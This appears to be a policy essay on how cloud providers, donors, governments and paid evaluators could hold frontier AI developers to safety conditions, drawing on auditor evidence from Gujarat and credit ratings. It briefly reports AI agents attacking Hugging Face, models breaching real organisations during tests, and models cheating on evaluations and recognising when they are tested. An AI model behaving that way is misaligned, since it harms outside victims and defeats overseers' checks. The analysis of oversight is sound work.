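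New capacity also takes time to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic says moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, although its software already runs on several kinds of chip.

A suspended developer could more easily rearrange the machines it has left. Anthropic treats its computing as a single resource for serving customers, training and research. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, nearly $7 for each dollar spent. At least two-thirds of its computing spending went on training, research and internal use. If one provider suspended it, Anthropic would probably take machines away from research to protect its sales. The suspension would then mostly delay future models. That's roughly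 what a provider would want when enforcing a condition such as a limit on a training run, but the suspension would do little about a dangerous model already on sale.

Scarcity also makes it easier for the provider to replace the lost income by renting the machines to others. If the provider in the invented example recovered 80% of its lost profit this way, a month's suspension would cost it $50 million instead of $250 million and would be worthwhile.

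Few buyers want tens of thousands of chips for just one month, however, so a provider could more easily find a new customer if it ended the contract altogether. Some sites would also be hard to fill. Amazon's Rainier campus, for example, is dedicated to Anthropic's models and uses Amazon's own chips, so a customer used to Nvidia's would have to adapt its software first.

All these advantages depend on the shortage. If supply catches up with demand, a suspended developer will find another provider quickly, and the old provider will have idle machines. A provider that wants safety conditions in its contracts therefore has more bargaining power now than it may have in a few years.

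### When a supplier buys the victim

Nvidia may soon bear more of the harm from attacks by AI agents, because it has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. Nvidia sells chips and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and that the Justice Department has been asking how the deal would affect competition.

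Hugging Face bore the losses from the July attack before Nvidia owned it. After the purchase, its owner will be one of the AI industry's main suppliers. If a developer's breach had a 2% chance of destroying Hugging Face, Nvidia's expected loss would be about $260 million, similar to the cost of a month's suspension in the invented example. But the July attack didn't destroy the company. If a typical attack cost 1% of the company's value, the same 2% chance would give an expected loss of only $2.6 million.

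Nvidia can protect itself more cheaply by improving Hugging Face's security than by disciplining a large customer, but that wouldn't protect the next victim. Nvidia also can't take back chips it has already sold, whereas a cloud provider can suspend a service. It could delay the next delivery, but a developer might see that as an abuse of Nvidia's position, and Justice Department officials have already been asking whether the company pressures its customers.

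### Acting together

Cloud providers could act together, as Visa and Mastercard did against Pornhub, by agreeing not to serve any developer that has broken a safety condition.

They would also risk breaking competition law. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular company. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas companies had refused to supply gas for its burners because an industry association had not approved them. It alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that the manufacturer's competitors helped make the decisions. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

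A general appeal to safety is a poor antitrust defence. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Cloud providers that restricted supply together would have to show that their arrangement did not unreasonably limit competition, however good their intentions.

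Cloud providers can lower the antitrust risk in several ways. Each could publish its own conditions and make its own decisions, because US law doesn't prohibit companies from behaving alike unless they have agreed to. They could adopt a standard written by an outside body and let evaluators decide who met it. They could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to their plan. A law imposing the same conditions on every provider would be safest, but providers would then be carrying out a legal duty instead of their own plan.

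Any joint scheme would also attract regulators' attention, because they are already interested in these companies. Anthropic says in its filing that its ties to the cloud providers have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more.

### Safety as a pretext

Developers have good reason to worry that a competitor would use safety conditions against them. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, the US Federal Trade Commission found that large cloud companies had favored big companies they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips. The same commercial interests could affect which safety breaches a provider takes seriously.

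Google would risk a contract worth about $17 billion a year, and the value of its own shares in Anthropic, if it falsely accused Anthropic of breaking safety conditions. This gives Google a reason to avoid false accusations, but a supplier that competes with a developer and owns none of it would have less to lose.

SpaceX is a more awkward case because it owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. But a right to terminate on 90 days' notice would let SpaceX harm Anthropic without mentioning safety, and forbidding safety conditions would not prevent that. A contract that let SpaceX terminate only for listed reasons, including serious safety breaches, would protect Anthropic better than the one SpaceX described in its S-1.

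The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues for neutrality rules, like those governments have long applied to utilities. Such rules could allow a provider to refuse service over a safety breach if it held every customer to the same standard. They would be hard to apply to the provider's own AI division, but an independent evaluator could at least publish findings on both that division and the outside developers the provider serves. Customers could then see whether Google was requiring Anthropic to pass a test that Gemini had not passed.

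### After the incidents of 2026

No cloud provider is publicly known to have suspended or restricted OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, or Anthropic over its own security failures. Anthropic's filing revealed failures involving four AI models and a month-long pause in AI training, according to a Hindustan Times headline.

Anthropic's suppliers have since agreed to sell it more. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic's minimum commitments were $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and it expected to spend up to $84.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business. By early November, these figures had risen to $121.3 billion, $44.9 billion and $120.5 billion. The companies may have negotiated some of the increases before they knew about the security failures. But the new contracts gave any supplier with serious doubts about Anthropic's safety an ideal time to raise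 them, because refusing would have cost it only a future sale.

Customers would have noticed a full suspension, and Anthropic would have had to explain the loss to investors, so the lack of any report is good evidence that nobody imposed one. It is much weaker evidence against milder measures, which could stay private. A provider may have asked for an explanation, delayed some capacity or made better security a condition of a new contract.

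The published contracts don't show whether suppliers have the right to enforce safety conditions. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo's list of them includes a chip lease and two office leases but no contract for cloud services. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements, which US rules allow for information that a company treats as private and considers immaterial to investors. A safety clause could exist in a contract that nobody outside the companies has seen.

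Even if providers had the right to act, they may not have known enough about the incidents to do so, or they may have thought the developers were already fixing the problems. A few incidents in one year are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a reluctance to lose money. But the incidents were serious and public, so a provider that intended to enforce its terms against a frontier developer would have had an unusually easy case to make.

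### When Microsoft wanted verification

A cloud provider may insist on an outside check when its own income depends on the result, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and under their earlier agreement OpenAI's board could decide alone when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. That decision would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim, and that OpenAI would continue the revenue payments until the panel did so.

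It is much harder to determine whether a developer has built AGI than whether it ran a required safety test, because people disagree about what AGI means, whereas a contract can name the test and the date. Microsoft still negotiated for a panel to judge whether OpenAI had built AGI, because a premature declaration by OpenAI could have cost it a great deal of money. A skipped safety test costs Microsoft nothing unless it leads to an incident, and even then Microsoft bears only part of the harm.

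The panel lost most of its financial importance within months, when Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026. The revenue payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's progress. As far as is publicly known, the panel had not verified anything before that revision.

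## Who pays outside evaluators, and can the work support itself?

An evaluator bears little of the harm from a disaster, so somebody has to pay it to monitor a developer. The money now comes from donors, developers, governments and investors.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 system cards, the public reports that developers issue with new models. It identified the organisation behind each evaluation cited in the cards and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases the developers fund them. Much of the money comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

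The study could include only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also choose which evaluations to cite in a system card, and a count of evaluations gives a quick test the same weight as a long investigation. Concentrated funding means that a few funders could greatly shrink outside evaluation by withdrawing their money, but it doesn't prove that any finding was biased.

### What the work costs

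Good staff are expensive and hard to find. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, says it must assess developers' increasingly complex arguments that their models are safe. It therefore needs people who could work for those developers, and has to compete with them on pay. Hashim illustrates the pay gap between developers and academia in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

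More money does not immediately solve evaluators' staffing problems. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The work is also getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. Evaluators then have to work out how a model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested.

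METR spends less on computing than it otherwise would because developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this support, METR could pay to use the developer's public models but couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

Evaluators that hold developers' secrets also need good security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent many of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

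An evaluator testing whether a model can break into computers has to let it try, and a mistake in the set-up may let the model reach and damage somebody's real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Some of the year's incidents involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers. METR's initial check of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents hacked anyone outside.

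If an outside company helps run a test that harms someone, the victim might sue that company, the developer or both. The two can agree on who will pay, but that usually won't stop the victim from suing either of them. One serious claim could bankrupt a small evaluator, so it needs insurance or a developer's promise to cover its losses. That promise would be another financial tie to the developer.

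### A permanent team at one developer

OpenAI's latest agreements show how large an outside team developers currently accept. On 16 November 2026 it signed up four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Earlier exercises were smaller. In one, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

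The table gives estimated costs for a permanent team of two possible sizes. The smaller team is the size of Apollo's. The larger has enough people to follow several models through training, test the safeguards and check whether managers keep to the company's safety policy.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Team of 6 | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, at $500,000 each including taxes and benefits | 3 | 10 |
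| Computing beyond what the developer supplies | 1 | 5 |
| Security | 0.5 | 2 |
| Legal advice and insurance | 0.5 | 3 |
| Management and premises, at 20% of the above | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 24 |

Hashim's comparison puts pay for an entry-level economist at Anthropic between about $240,000 and $370,000, so $500,000 is a plausible average for experienced researchers, including taxes and benefits. The other figures are guesses, and insurance could cost far more if the team runs dangerous cyber tests.

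Even so, a frontier developer could easily afford the larger team. The team's estimated cost of $24 million is less than five hours of revenue at the rate of Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026. If the team cost twice that, it would still take about 0.1% of a year's sales at the same rate.

Staffing the teams would be harder. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so placing teams of 20 at two developers would take up most of its staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to worry about whether its business will dry up after an unfavourable report. That risk depends on what the buyer wanted from the audit.

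### Donors

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work from a single funding initiative, more than METR's total contributions that year. If METR spent the whole $71 million on one team of 20, it could keep that team at a single developer for about three years.

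METR does not accept money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), which lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among METR's funders. It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026).

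These donors are paying for information that the public and governments can use, so they will probably keep paying after an unfavourable report. In November 2026, METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Some of the key findings were redacted. The report is only a mild test of METR's independence, since Anthropic had itself been saying that AI was speeding up its research.

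Donors can also influence findings in the other direction, because a foundation that gives money out of fear of AI may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding nothing wrong. Critics have also asked whether METR's donors are independent of the developers. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR through foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, replied that it had not received the shares. A ban on gifts from a developer's employees would not by itself exclude gifts from its shareholders.

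Donations can also stop for reasons unrelated to an evaluator's work. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety. The newsletter also estimates that one foundation, Good Ventures, has provided 30% to 40% of the AI safety research funding it could trace. If Good Ventures changed its priorities, many organisations would have to find new money at the same time.

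### Fees from developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes a list of its paying clients. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In 2026, OpenAI also paid it for an audit of the data. Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on the same problems. Epoch AI has also worked for the EU AI Office, an investment firm and METR, which makes it less dependent on any one developer.

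Developers who pay for private testing often want accurate bad news, because they would rather find a model's weaknesses before customers or attackers do. They have good reason to rehire an evaluator after a critical private report, so private testing can support itself commercially.

An unfavourable public verdict is worth much less to the developer than a favourable one. It may reduce sales, delay a release or give a plaintiff evidence, and the benefits go largely to other people. The developer can respond by hiring a different evaluator for its next model. Other industries offer much better evidence than AI does on whether the risk of being replaced makes evaluators more lenient.

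### Accenture's appointment

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic appointed Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, enough for eight of the larger teams in the table, so the money presumably also covers recruitment, training and tools. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

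The two companies had already set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, its programming tool, and called this its largest deployment ever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that this business overlaps with the new role.

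Accenture's evaluators may therefore find faults in a product that their colleagues sell. Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture makes a yearly profit of $100 million from helping companies use Claude and $20 million from evaluating it. If a critical report led clients to cancel a fifth of the Claude projects, Accenture would lose about $20 million, as much as it makes from a year of evaluation, even if Anthropic did nothing to punish it.

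Accenture has some advantages over a small nonprofit. It can survive without Anthropic's fees, and Anthropic wouldn't want to offend such a large customer. Accenture's clients also expect sound advice, and they might leave if it recommended Claude while hiding a serious problem. But these advantages help only if Accenture's managers are willing to risk the rest of the relationship with Anthropic over a report.

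On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that frontier developers neither own nor govern, and said these evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with them". They also opposed tying payment to the findings.

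Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. But the letter's minimum conditions don't rule out an ordinary fee from the developer, so an evaluator with no other business with Anthropic could take the same money and still meet them. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator's pay may depend on its findings in practice, if the developer can decline to renew the contract after a bad report. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

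### Governments

A government can pay for evaluations out of taxes and use the results to decide how to protect the public. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the task force that became the UK AI Security Institute. At recent exchange rates, that would pay for the larger team at one developer for about five years.

An unfavourable finding gives a government more reason to keep funding the institute, because it has learned something it may need to act on. But a government that wants investment from AI companies may be less keen to publish the finding. A new minister can also cut the institute's budget for reasons unrelated to its results.

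Governments have sometimes relied on tests that donors paid for. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American institutes used several such tests, including a cybersecurity test and tasks written by METR, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force to test models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office. At the salaries in the table, that grant would not pay one researcher for six months.

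Officials could also hire outside evaluators instead of building a large staff. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists partnerships between governments and contractors as one of four ways to develop tests, and recommends measures to support a market for such tests. A contractor would answer to the government instead of the developer, though it could still have the same problem as Accenture if it sold other services to developers.

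### Investors

Vals AI, a company that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. It has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

Investors are paying for a share of Vals AI's future profits, so its customers matter more. A bank choosing between models will pay for a report that exposes a model's mistakes because it helps the bank avoid a bad purchase. Selling to such buyers is probably the best commercial basis for an evaluator that developers don't pay. Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told Fortune that large businesses might also demand audits before buying AI models.

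But the bank cares mostly about its own losses. It would pay to find out whether a model miscalculates loan repayments. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Customers can therefore fund an evaluator that checks quality without funding the tests that matter most for public safety.

Investors in an evaluator may also profit by selling it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. An evaluator whose most likely buyer is a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even if it charges the developer nothing.

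### A pooled fund

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. By the estimate above, a contribution in the middle of that range would pay for a permanent team of 20.

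An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. It would set minimum standards for assessors and replace each company's assessor after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund would make it harder for a developer to punish its evaluator. Suppose five developers contribute equally, and one stops paying after a bad report. The fund would lose 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator that the developer paid directly would lose the whole contract. The fund could also give that evaluator work at another company.

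However, a voluntary fund is vulnerable to the free-riding that Olson described. If outside assessments increase public trust in AI, developers that didn't pay benefit too. The contributors might also all prefer lenient assessors and press the fund to choose them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial money, which would give developers influence over the fund from the start. But their interests aren't identical, since each might welcome strict assessments of its competitors.

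A charge on capital spending would also not cover the rent that developers such as Anthropic pay for computing. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three main cloud providers average about $35 billion a year, so applying the 0.05% rate to them would raise about $17.5 million more a year.

Putting one fund in charge of choosing assessors creates a different risk, because an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers could lose work at every developer at once. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Donors and governments could reduce this risk by continuing to pay some evaluators separately.

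Replacing assessors regularly may work badly while there are so few of them. A new team might need several months to understand a developer's systems, and the most qualified replacement may already be working for a competitor. The fund also can't make a developer admit its chosen assessor or show the assessor anything useful.

Developers could fund evaluators in advance and give up control of the money. They could still object to a report, but they could no longer cut off the evaluator's pay. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its assets each year, $600 million would support a team of 20 indefinitely, and $3 billion would support a team of that size at each of five developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone were more than 40 times the $3 billion.

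## Do inspectors report honestly when the inspected company pays them?

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. For years each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly, much as Anthropic chose and pays Accenture. In 2009 four economists and the state's pollution regulator stopped some of these factories from choosing their auditors or paying them directly. The results are the best evidence we have on how much an inspector's honesty depends on who chooses and pays it.

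### A trial with 473 factories

Under the old system, an auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported the results to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports, and no audit firm could inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row.

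Few people trusted the reports. An official quoted in Pande (2016) had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, but no proof. Factory owners went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator never did anything with the reports. The audits were also suspiciously cheap. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

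The economists randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

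Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some factories still under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, with 73% just below it, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, but the true figure was about 56%. That gap of 29 percentage points fell to about 5 under the new system.

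Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new system than at a factory that paid it directly, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The factories also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall. Most of it was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest reports probably changed a factory's behaviour only if it expected the regulator to act on them. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with fewer than 10% when a reading was less than 1.5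 times the limit.

### What the trial can't separate

The trial had too few factories to test random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks separately. Every factory under the new system got all three, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, and something else may have changed that year. Auditors whom the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

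Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, those whom factories knew to be lenient would still attract clients. Random assignment alone would have done little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300.

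### What an auditor has to lose

An auditor caught covering up for one client could damage its reputation with its other clients and lose future profits from them. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that large audit firms are therefore more independent than small ones, because they have more client business at stake.

A simple version of the argument needs three numbers. Let w be one client's share of the evaluator's total profit, r the chance that this client drops the evaluator after an honest but critical report, and q the chance that a dishonest report comes to light and costs the evaluator all its clients. Honesty then pays if

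q > r × w.

The table applies this rule to an evaluator that cares only about money. The people who work at real evaluators also have consciences, and many took the job because they worry about AI.

| Evaluator's clients | Client's share of profit (w) | Chance of losing the client (r) | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure (q) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 equal clients | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
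| 5 equal clients | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 clients, one of which provides 60% of profit | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 equal clients that rarely retaliate | 20% | 10% | 2% |

A big accounting firm resembles the first row. An evaluator that works only for frontier developers resembles one of the other rows, because it has only about five large potential clients. Suppose a dishonest report comes to light only if the model causes a disaster, which has a 2% chance, as in the earlier examples. If a critical report always loses the client, the evaluator would need more than 50 equal-sized clients for honesty to be more profitable.

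An inspector's sources of income matter as well as its number of clients. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled a credit rating agency, a company that grades how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex financial products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and if its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. An evaluator's excellent record is therefore weaker evidence of future honesty than it seems.

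Five frontier developers might count as a single line of business. They can read each other's published safety reports, so all of them would soon learn which evaluator was strict. If one harsh report could cost an evaluator all five clients, w becomes the share of its profit that comes from frontier developers. An evaluator that earns 20% of its profit from them and the rest from banks and hospitals needs a 20% chance of exposure to keep it honest, while one that earns 80% from them needs an 80% chance, which is unrealistic.

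### Shopping for a good result

A developer can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) study borrowers that ask several agencies for a rating and buy only the most favourable one. They find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a single agency, because competition gives the borrower more ratings to choose from.

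Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that a competent evaluator misses 20% of the time. If the developer hires one evaluator, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If it quietly hires several and publishes only the most favorable result, the chance rises to 36% with two evaluators and 67% with five, assuming they make their mistakes independently. The chance rises even though nobody lies and each evaluator's error rate stays at 20%.

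Developers already decide which outside evaluations to mention in their system cards, so in principle nothing stops them from commissioning several and mentioning only the favorable ones. For credit ratings, Bolton and his co-authors propose making clients pay before they see a rating and requiring every rating to be published. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in a deal with New York's attorney general.

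Reputation may also be a weaker check on inspectors when that check is most needed. Bolton and his co-authors expect rating agencies to be more lenient in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and agencies are less likely to get caught. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a good reputation depends on factors including fees and competition for analysts. AI is in a boom now, and evaluators already compete with developers for staff.

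### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled risky home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Mathis and his co-authors found that, other things being equal, the share of these securities with the top AAA rating from the three main agencies rose over eight years. Their model predicts such a rise as rating these securities becomes more profitable, but the agencies could also have made honest mistakes about a new product during a long rise in house prices.

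Duflo and colleagues cite two studies whose findings are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team handling new business, and that the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

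Marandola's *Credit Rating Agencies* says the agencies lost credibility when they failed to foresee the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. That didn't fix the problem, and within a few years they were giving top ratings to securities that failed.

Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation can keep ratings sound even when borrowers pay for them, and they draw attention to regulators' reliance on ratings. If a bank can hold less capital against a AAA security, it wants the AAA rating whether or not it is accurate. Accreditation for AI evaluators could create the same problem. A developer that got legal protection from a certificate would value it even if nobody believed it, so an evaluator with a poor reputation could still sell one.

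### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited and approved Enron's accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument Andersen had a strong incentive to be strict.

Andersen lost its business, as DeAngelo's argument says a dishonest auditor might. Clients left, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after staff destroyed Enron documents. Andersen then stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

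One likely reason the risk of losing the whole firm didn't make Andersen more careful is that the people who dealt with Enron worked in Andersen's Houston office, where Enron was an enormous client. For a partner whose career depended on that account, w was much higher than for the firm. Most of the Andersen employees who later lost their jobs had never worked on the Enron account.

The same could happen at Accenture. The firm as a whole has a lot to lose from a dishonest report, but the managers who decide what goes into it may think mostly about their own unit.

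Enron is only one case, however, and research on ordinary audits partly contradicts the pattern seen there. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies that found auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the local office. Fear of lawsuits may explain this, since a big client's failure can badly damage an office. Conservative reports aren't always accurate, but these auditors were not more lenient with the clients that paid them most. Even in Gujarat's old system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

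Payment by the client doesn't always corrupt an audit. Financial auditors know that if a company fails, its investors will probably read the old accounts and sue them. But an AI evaluator who writes a lenient report may never be questioned about it if it doesn't lead to an accident.

### If someone else chose the evaluator

Having a third party assign evaluators can reduce r, the chance of losing the client. If it cut r from 100% to 5%, the chance of exposure needed to make honesty profitable for an evaluator with five equal clients would fall from 20% to 1%. It also stops a developer from shopping around for a favorable evaluator, as long as the developer can't commission other evaluations and publish those instead.

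The leadership of Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but these took effect across the state only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have a say. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, and nobody has to publish the audit, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

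Random assignment would be harder with frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same readings. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires different experts from testing how well it hides its intentions, and there may be only one or two suitable teams for each. Assignments would probably also have to last longer than in Gujarat, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for audits where the auditor needs time to get to know the client.

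But longer assignments bring inspectors closer to the people they inspect. Some psychologists argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they mean to be honest. The Gujarat result suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. An embedded evaluator may work beside the developer's staff for years, and may hope to get a job there at a much higher salary.

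### If the money came from a pool

A pool protects an evaluator's income after it gives a developer a bad report. It also stops developers from bargaining the price so low that no evaluator can afford to do the work properly. Inspected companies in Gujarat seem to have pushed prices down that far.

Who pays may matter less than who sets the price. In Gujarat's statewide system, factories pay for their audits again, but at a fixed rate and to an auditor they didn't choose. The trial didn't test that version, so we can't be sure it works as well as the pool did.

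A pool doesn't determine how much work the evaluator does for its fee. Auditors in Gujarat measured a standard list of pollutants, so the researchers could estimate a fair price. An evaluator looking for unknown dangers in a new model has no such list, so a fixed fee rewards it for stopping early.

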